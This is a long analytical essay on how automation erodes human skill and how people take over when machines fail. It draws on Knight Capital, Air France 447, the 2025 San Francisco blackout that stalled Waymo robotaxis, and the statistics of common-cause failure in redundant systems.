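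### What the data behind the model can support

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and flying, using one measured decline in each field to set one constant. One constant can always be set to match one measurement, so the fit does not test the model. They also left learning out of the formula for these estimates, which reduces it to simple exponential forgetting. The threshold comes from the interaction of learning, forgetting and delegation, so these data do not test it.

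Some of the declines do not measure forgetting. The 17% for school pupils is the gap between two groups who were learning new material, so one group may just have learned less. For pilots, the paper treats a 38% failure rate on awareness tasks as a 38% loss of skill, but a failure rate does not show how much skill was lost. If every pilot started just above the pass mark, a slight decline would make them all fail. Without an earlier test, nobody knows how many would have failed anyway.

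The larger test used mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with each country's internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model accounted for 94.6% of the variation in scores. Internet use is a poor measure of how much mathematics pupils hand to machines, and it rose alongside many other things that could affect schools. These data cannot establish a cause, a limit acknowledged in the paper.

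The paper's comparison with simpler models is also doubtful. It uses BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The paper's model scores 521 with three parameters, while separate straight lines for each country score 541 with 30. But the skill equation also needs a starting value for each of the 15 countries, because one shared value could not fit countries as far apart as Finland and Indonesia. Counting those values as parameters would add about 69 points, raising the model's score to about 590, which is worse than the score for the straight lines.

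Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis that needs long-term studies. The model is useful for showing how delegation and forgetting can reinforce each other, but its numbers should not guide policy.

### A trap that depends on effort

Economists have found a similar trap without assuming that people forget. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts from the fact that people who work something out for themselves often add to shared knowledge. For example, a programmer who solves a problem and posts the answer online helps others with the same problem. People consider only their own benefit when deciding how much effort to make, so they already contribute less than would be best for everyone. AI advice tailored to their situation reduces their effort further.

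In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, AI advice improves each person's decisions at first. But shared general knowledge shrinks, and the advice becomes less useful because people need that knowledge to act well on it. If the advice is accurate enough, and people respond by cutting their effort sharply, general knowledge eventually disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues find that deliberately making the advice less precise could prevent this, and that better ways of sharing what people learn always help. When they allow AI to generate some new knowledge by itself, general knowledge still collapses, but not to zero.

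*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that the collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort. Professional norms, curiosity or an employer's rules may keep them learning even when they could manage without it. As in *The enrichment paradox*, the outcome depends on what people keep doing while the AI works, and employers and professions can influence that.

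### How one firm relearned its work

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that old skills do not return by themselves when an organisation withdraws a system, because skilled staff have left, unwritten knowledge has gone and the remaining people have lost confidence in their own judgement. Organisations often assume that the skills will return. Neither of the paper's two main cases shows the loss directly. One is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned, and Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows how it affected recruiters' judgement. The other, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, mainly illustrates lasting harm to families and to trust in government.

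The northern European accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila's team studied is a better test. The staff did not regain their skills when the software went, and they had to study for roughly two years before they were clearly improving. The firm had several advantages. The accounting rules were public, outside teachers knew them, and some of the accountants had done the work before. The software's makers were still in business and could correct the reports in the meantime, and clients and the tax agency could wait.

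In the skill equation, the firm's skill started above zero, its ε was high and it had stopped delegating. An organisation that runs specialised equipment might have none of these advantages. If the equipment's manufacturer has closed and its former operators have retired, the staff would have to work out much of the process again by trial and error, possibly on equipment that other people depend on every day.

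## Noticing a failure and taking over in time

People who have kept their skills must still use them before the damage is done. A takeover has four steps: someone notices that something is wrong, understands it well enough to respond, decides what to do and does it. The takeover succeeds if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm becomes unavoidable

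The time needed to take over and the time available are both measured from the moment the fault begins, so a late alarm leaves less time to react. Takeover times also vary. Suppose drivers' times follow a bell curve, with an average of 15 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If they have 20 seconds to take over, about one driver in six will be too late. Designers therefore have to allow for slow takeovers as well as average ones.

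The time available differs greatly between systems. Schwarz cites data suggesting that when a car asks a driver who has left most of the driving to it to take over, the driver needs about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to steady the car fully. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 460 metres in 15 seconds and 1.2 kilometres in 40. This delay is acceptable if the car can warn the driver well before a motorway exit. But a stopped lorry 100 metres ahead is only about three seconds away, so the car has to brake by itself.

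Airline pilots have to respond to some warnings within a few seconds, but have much longer to deal with other faults. Power grid controllers often have more time. American reliability rules generally give them up to 30 minutes to correct the most serious overloads, but once lines start to trip one after another, the cascade can be over in minutes. In automated trading, a firm can exceed its own limits in about a second.

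### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a faulty software update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the signal that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that the function used to determine when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

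So when the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning.

The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. At the average rate, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the limit in the first second, too fast for anyone to enforce it by hand.

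Knight's staff had time to prevent the failure before trading began. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the disabled function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began to run the old function too.

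The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it grew evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $50 million. Staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault, but Knight had no procedure for when to do it. Where stopping a system does little harm, a rule to stop first and diagnose later lets staff act without waiting for the diagnosis, which is the slowest step.

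### Why monitoring is hard

Some operators take over late because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people cannot watch an uneventful display for much more than half an hour. Others do so because they trust the machine too much, which can happen even when they behave sensibly. If a machine fails once in 10,000 hours, an operator who works 2,000 hours a year will see a failure about once in five years. In between, every check confirms that the machine was right, so the operator gradually checks less. An operator with a more reliable machine has even less reason to check.

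People who watch a machine also lose track of the current state of the process, which Bainbridge's manual operators came in early to learn. Researchers call this knowledge *situation awareness*, and it includes what changed recently and what is likely to happen next. Someone without it has to work this out after the alarm sounds, which lengthens the second step of a takeover.

How much attention people withdraw probably depends on the system. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when partial automation was on, while others did not. Earlier findings on whether it changed drivers' mental workload were also mixed.

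### Experiments in which the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this loss of awareness with a navigation task. Participants used an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice or make decisions, and kept different amounts of control. When the expert system failed, people with less situation awareness took longer to make decisions. The amount of control they had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they were receiving information passively instead of actively processing it. This loss of awareness can slow down even people who have lost none of their skill.

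Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of four kinds of work, or did them more fully: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and compared that order with the order of the results. A correlation of +1 means the measured quantity always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

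| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped while it worked but made performance worse after it broke down. The correlations measure how consistent these patterns were, not how large the losses were. Awareness fell as automation increased in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which the degree of automation made almost no difference to performance after a breakdown.

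The best-known result of the meta-analysis comes from six experiments that compared systems that only supplied or analysed information with systems that also chose what to do. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. However, the individual results show that only two of the six experiments measured such performance, and both were carried out by researchers who later wrote the meta-analysis. The effect is plausible because people who choose actions have to keep track of the situation, but a correlation from two experiments is weak evidence that the boundary between analysing information and choosing actions matters more than other boundaries.

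Another experiment somewhat supports the idea. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and in one condition the pilot decided when to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they made that decision than under full automation. The researchers concluded that pilots should keep the final decision.

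### Do the results apply to real workplaces?

Most participants in the pooled experiments were students. Three experiments used experts in realistic simulations, and the researchers found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, though three experiments are too few to rule out an effect. None of the 18 experiments trained people by exposing them to a failure beforehand, so they do not show how much such training would help.

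Jamieson and Skraaning raised a more basic objection, doubting that researchers can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They preferred to study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from the findings.

Another critic, Kaber, questioned whether the general approach was useful to designers. Wickens, who had co-written the meta-analysis, defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

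Jamieson and Skraaning are right that an engineer cannot use an average correlation to predict how a particular control room will perform. A plant may have better displays than a laboratory, and its operators may have years of experience. But if laboratory results do not carry over, the plant's owner also has no basis for assuming that its operators will cope. The owner would have to test them on a realistic failure.

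### Supervising AI systems

Even ordinary reviewing can go wrong with newer AI systems. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, reports that people and AI together tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgement and decision tasks. People working with AI did better at creating content. An employer might see the decision results as a reason to remove the human reviewer.

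Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases, and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors but wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers. The reviewer removes 0.6 percentage points of error and adds almost 1, so the combined error rate rises to about 2.4%. If conditions change and the AI is wrong half the time, the same reviewer cuts the error rate from 50% to 35.5%. Removing the reviewer would improve results in ordinary cases but leave no protection in unfamiliar conditions. In practice, a reviewer used to a 2% error rate may catch fewer than 30% of the errors when conditions change.

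Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, drew together research on these problems from medicine, journalism and other fields. They argue that people become complacent and lose situation awareness when organisations reduce their role to clicking buttons. People who receive too many warnings or requests for approval start to ignore important ones. When several AI agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a supervisor may see that the final result is wrong but be unable to tell where the error began.

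Ahmed and colleagues describe how a detailed explanation of an AI's recommendation can overload a busy clinician, who then relies on the recommendation more. Their paper is a synthesis with no new experiment, and it does not measure how long people take to recover when an AI system fails. Measuring recovery time would be more useful for judging human backup than another comparison of average accuracy.

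### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams later recovered the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres, and the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, published its final report in July 2012. The recordings provide an almost second-by-second record of the crew's attempt to take over.

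The captain had gone to rest shortly before, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The less experienced one was flying from the right-hand seat. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the copilot flying takes control and raises the nose |
| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
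| 02:10:50 | The other copilot starts calling the captain |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 02:11:06 | All three speed displays agree |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns and the stall warning stops |
| 02:12:02 | Both copilots say that they have no valid displays |
| 02:13:32 | The copilot flying says that they are reaching 10,000 feet |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends |

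Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. When the measurements stopped agreeing, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to support the aircraft, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

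In the first minute, the copilot who was flying raised the nose so far that the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other copilot saw the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. When the continuous stall warning began, he set full thrust and raised the nose again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

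When the captain of Air France Flight 447 returned to the cockpit, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. He had not seen what led to this, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. The BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover. The crew had therefore had about 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected to regain control, and doing so became harder with each second.

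The pilots noticed the problem at once, because an alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected. Within about ten seconds they recognised that something was wrong with the speeds. But they never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and none of the three ever identified the stall. The original fault, blocked probes, produced wrong readings on any one display for no more than about a minute.

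### What practice explains, and what it does not

The BEA called the copilot's first control movements abrupt and excessive. It attributed them to surprise, made worse by a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. Neither copilot had trained to do this or to handle unreliable airspeed at that height. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, in simulator sessions where they knew a stall was coming.

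The pilots had mainly never acquired this skill. An internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly by hand, which may partly reflect skills lost through disuse, but the investigators did not measure how much these three pilots had forgotten. Lack of practice also does not fully explain why the copilot kept raising the nose. The BEA listed several possible reasons, including overload and an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, but could not choose between them.

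The displays made the failure much harder to understand. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings differed, but they displayed no message about it. Instead, the crew saw a quick succession of messages about the consequences. One of these gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could suggest a danger of flying too fast. The flight director's steering guidance disappeared and came back with an instruction to climb. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. No visual display confirmed the stall warning.

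The stall warning also had a serious design flaw. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated measurements of the wing's angle to the air as invalid and silenced the warning. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, the copilot responded to the restarted warning by raising the nose, which was the wrong response but stopped the warning.

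Other crews' responses to similar failures make it hard to blame only the crew of Air France 447. The BEA examined earlier cases in which airliners lost their airspeed readings in cruise. None of those crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. They survived because their aircraft stayed close to their flight paths. A pilot with more practice at high altitude might have made smaller control movements and kept Air France 447 flying without understanding the fault.

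Better displays would have helped at a different step. A clear message that the speed readings were unreliable could have led the crew to the right procedure. That procedure is the closest pilots have to a safe stop, because it gives them a nose angle and a thrust setting that keep the aircraft safe while they diagnose the problem.

Both copilots had completed a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but it did not include the many messages they faced over the Atlantic. The BEA thought this difference might explain why they did not recognise the situation. Repeating the same exercise more often would probably not have been enough to prepare them.

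### Authority and ability

The captain had not clearly told the two copilots who was in charge. He had implied that it was the copilot flying, but the other had more than twice as many flying hours and soon took the lead informally. At 02:11:37 the more experienced copilot took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately. Clearer authority might have helped, though neither copilot had recognised the stall.

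The legal dispute was about whether the companies had prepared the crew to cope. In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The court held that Air France had failed to train its pilots for the emergency and that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines' crews properly. The presiding judge said of the pilots, "They went as far as their abilities allowed." AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal. Regulators had changed the rules for airspeed sensors and pilot training after the crash.

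The pilots of Air France 447 had full authority to intervene, and their controls worked to the end. At Knight Capital, someone could presumably have disconnected the router within minutes, but staff had no instructions about when to do it. An employer can solve Knight's problem by writing down who may stop a system and under what conditions. Giving people the ability to take over is harder, because they need enough time, usable information and practice with unexpected failures. A reviewer may have the authority to reject any of an AI system's decisions, but has little chance of recognising a bad one with only ten seconds for each decision and the system's own summary to go on.

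## When many machines stop and ask for help at once

A safe stop gives people more time to take over, because the machine halts and waits for an answer. This works as long as the halt does little harm and someone answers soon. When a single event makes a whole fleet stop and ask for help, both conditions may fail.

### Why a safe stop works for one machine

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ remote assistants to help the vehicles' software with situations like unusual road closures. The software keeps control of steering and brakes. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the US senator Edward Markey that if no assistant responds, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said in its own letter to Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the situation before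 the assistant replies.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide and more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. That can be plenty when cars need help independently of one another. If each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, about 50 requests arrive in an average minute, and chance alone will rarely push the number above 70. If each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. A manager who looked only at ordinary days would therefore think the company had more assistants than it needed.

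Where the car stops also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, distinguishes a car that reaches a "minimal risk condition", for example by parking at the roadside, from one that pauses in a lane of traffic. Other drivers can usually get round one paused car, but half a dozen can block a junction.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the car waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

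At first Waymo would not say how often its cars had stalled (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later it gave the figures to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, almost two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the regulator's rules. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons such as congestion.

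The times below come from that filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote on behalf of itself and the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| About 14:20 | A Waymo car obstructs fire crews arriving at the substation |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
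| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problems with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

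Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thought many more had gone unrecorded because its staff were busy with the emergency. The city acknowledged that it could not easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The hotline had failed once before, in June 2025, when Waymo did not deal with the problem until the mayor sent a text message.

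Besides the backlog of questions from cars, dispatchers were waiting for the hotline, and immobile cars were waiting for someone to fetch them. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, estimates that clearing a robotaxi stoppage takes about 20 minutes on average, GSMinfo reports in *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. At that rate, 63 retrievals would take a crew about 21 hours.

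Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The city's records show a car in the way of the fire crews at 14:20 and hotline calls from about 15:00, so some cars were causing problems well before the surge in requests. Those cars may have stopped for reasons other than the dark signals.

### How the backlog grows

Waymo has not published how long requests waited, how many arrived or how long each took to answer, so the figures for demand and handling time here are illustrative. If 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, they clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After half an hour it reaches 1,800 requests, and a new request waits 1,800 ÷ 140, or about 13 minutes.

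The delay also outlasts the surge. If demand then drops to 100 requests a minute, the assistants can clear only 40 requests a minute from the backlog and need another 45 minutes to catch up.

This calculation assumes that new requests keep coming however many cars are already waiting. That suits a very large fleet, but a stopped car normally has only one request open at a time, so 829 cars could never have built up a backlog of 1,800. If all 829 are on the road and each drives for four minutes between requests, then at 140 answers a minute each car gets an answer about every six minutes (829 ÷ 140). It spends four of those minutes driving and nearly two waiting, so about 270 cars are standing still at any moment, many of them at junctions.

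On these assumptions, a shortage of assistants alone would not explain very long waits. Waymo matches each request only with an assistant certified for that type of task, so fewer than 70 may have been able to help. Just after the blackout, Smith suggested that companies might also manage the queue badly. When five robotaxis are stuck in a line, an answer to the third is useless until the first two move, and by then the third may need a new one, which makes other cars wait longer.

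### Who should have stopped the cars

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

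Waymo said at the time that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions. At a city hearing in March 2026, its managers said they had not paused service at once because their protocol was to get passengers to their destinations safely, The Voice of San Francisco reported. They also said the power company's estimates of when supply would return had been too optimistic, and they apologised for communicating poorly with the city. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called the company and asked it to get the cars off the road immediately, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

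Koopman is right that the cars could mostly drive in these conditions, since they crossed thousands of dark signals. But the design was partly at fault. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule when it had few cars, and acknowledged that it now needed to adapt the rule to a much larger fleet.

Suspending service earlier would have helped less than disconnecting the faulty router would have at Knight Capital, because the robotaxis still had to drive somewhere. On the way to a depot, a car may meet more dark traffic signals and send more requests for help. That may be partly why the city's reports peaked after the suspension. To avoid this, an operator has to start withdrawing cars before the queue of requests forms.

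Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. It also told the hearing that it had created a system for prioritizing problems and given its hotline staff more training.

The disruptions reported since then had other causes, so they do not test the blackout fix. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo partly blamed unplanned road closures, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*. A car with a low battery that waits long enough for advice can end up needing a tow.

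Waymo tracked the storm that brought flooding to the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. This response was much closer to what Koopman had recommended. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams.

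### More staff or fewer questions

Waymo would need 100 assistants to keep pace with the illustrative 200 requests a minute. On the ordinary day described earlier, about 25 of them would be busy at any time. Calling in extra people during an emergency is cheaper than keeping all 100 on duty, but slower. If 30 more arrive after half an hour, the backlog stops growing but does not shrink, and a new request still waits nine minutes. Reserve staff would also need regular practice, and Waymo already recertifies its assistants every six months.

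Cummings nevertheless wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). California has regulated one of the queues by requiring companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies must also direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an order from local emergency officials (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*), though a car stuck in a jam may be unable to leave.

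A company can instead set its cars to request help less often. In the example, cutting requests by 30% would be enough to stop the backlog growing, but more cars would cross without an assistant checking first. If an assistant would have prevented one dangerous crossing in every 2,000 requests, dropping 60 requests a minute for three hours would allow about five dangerous crossings.

The second opinion may be worth less than that, because assistants also make mistakes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their assistants intervene, so outsiders cannot judge how much safety a company would lose by cutting requests for help.

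Grouping identical requests is the most promising way to handle the surge of requests during a blackout. Waymo's new regional marking does roughly this, since one decision about an area can replace hundreds of separate questions. But grouping can miss local details. In December, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car should follow the officer rather than the four-way rule. If someone marks the wrong area, or forgets to remove the mark when the power returns, every car there gets the same wrong information. A company could limit this risk by grouping only the simplest cases and still sending a separate request when a police officer is in the road.

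Operators can also put fewer cars on the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it will make fewer cars available if its assistants have too much work. People then lose a means of transport when they may need it most. One San Francisco resident told Fortune that he had ordered an Uber to the airport because the blackout had closed his station.

### Recovery without people

All these remedies assume that the cars can still reach the company. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some of them in fast-moving traffic. A screen in one car showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, according to local media reports cited in The Standard's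 *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

The police gave no detailed cause. A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), blames a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. If so, more assistants would not have helped, because the cars could not have received their answers. The commentary adds that a draft national standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle a lost connection using their own systems. Waymo says its cars can already keep driving to a suitable parking place if they lose contact.

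Robots under water or in space have to recover alone more often, because an operator usually cannot intervene. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports from about 450 dives by Sentry, a deep-sea research robot whose dives typically last 12 to 24 hours. On one dive, a methane sensor fixed to the outside caused uneven drag, which made Sentry hard to control above 0.6 metres a second. Sentry finished its survey, though its path wandered, and the operators planned to limit its speed on later dives.

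Sentry coped with the fault, but people worked out the remedy. Thierauf and Scheutz want robots to work out more remedies themselves, by linking a fault to the conditions in which it occurs so that the robot's planning software can avoid them. They offer a classification of failures as a basis for such software. They write that recovery routines are currently often fixed responses to failures the developers anticipated, so the robot has no response to anything else.

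A car has less room for error than Sentry, because it shares the road with other people and may have nowhere to pull over. The simplest recovery routine for a blackout would be a time limit. If no assistant answered within, for example, a minute, the car would cross carefully under the four-way-stop rule or park at the kerb. The company would then lose the human check when the software was least certain.

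Waymo could use its own records to estimate how much safety would be lost by limiting how long a car waits for an assistant. It told the regulator that without an expert review of each stop, it cannot always tell whether the car needed an assistant's help. Reviewing the December stops could show how often the assistant's answer differed from what the car would have done anyway. If the two almost always agreed, a time limit would reduce safety only slightly in a similar blackout. After an earthquake, however, the same limit could send hundreds of cars towards damaged roads that none of them recognised as unsafe.

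## Why backups and copies fail together

Waymo's cars stalled across San Francisco on the same evening because they ran the same software and encountered the same unlit traffic lights. Engineers usually protect a system through redundancy, which means adding spare units. A spare helps only if it still works when the first unit has failed. If two units fail independently, each with probability p, both fail with probability p², so two units that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million.

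Common-cause failures make this far more likely. Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a share β of each unit's failures has a common cause, which disables both units, and that the other failures are independent:

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The table uses p = 0.001. Its last column adds a third unit, which the common cause also disables.

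| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two units fail | All of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, adding a second unit makes total failure about ten times rarer, whereas it would be a thousand times rarer if the units failed independently. A third unit adds almost nothing, because the chance of total failure cannot fall below βp, the chance of a common-cause failure, however many units there are.

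β depends on the kind of fault. It can be low for worn-out disks or power cuts if the units have separate rooms and power supplies. It is close to 1 for a software error in identical copies, as in the British flight-planning failure of 2023. An engineer who estimates β from everyday breakdowns will therefore underestimate it for inputs outside the tested range.

### Programs written by different people

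One remedy is to make the units different. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing them with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After passing 200 tests, all 27 ran the same million random cases, and the researchers checked their answers against a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was wrong less than 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, including two cases where eight failed, while only about 126 such cases would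 be expected if the programs failed independently.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults turned up at both universities. For example, when the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

Programmers do not have to copy from one another for this to happen. It is enough that some cases are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed in a 1985 analysis. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given case. Averaged over all cases, one program fails with probability E[θ], and two fail together with probability

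E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between cases. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, each program has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard case, and no program fails on an easy one. A single program then fails once in a thousand cases, and two programs fail together once in ten thousand, which is about the rate a β of 0.1 would give.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming casual and the problem small, and thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

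Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had not tested for independence, and that different faults can still make two programs fail on the same case. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs that found dependent failures. That study used development methods close to UCLA's, and one of the critics had taken part in it. The reply is persuasive about independence, but it doesn't show how much dependence there is between large industrial programs, since both sides had studied small programs written by students.

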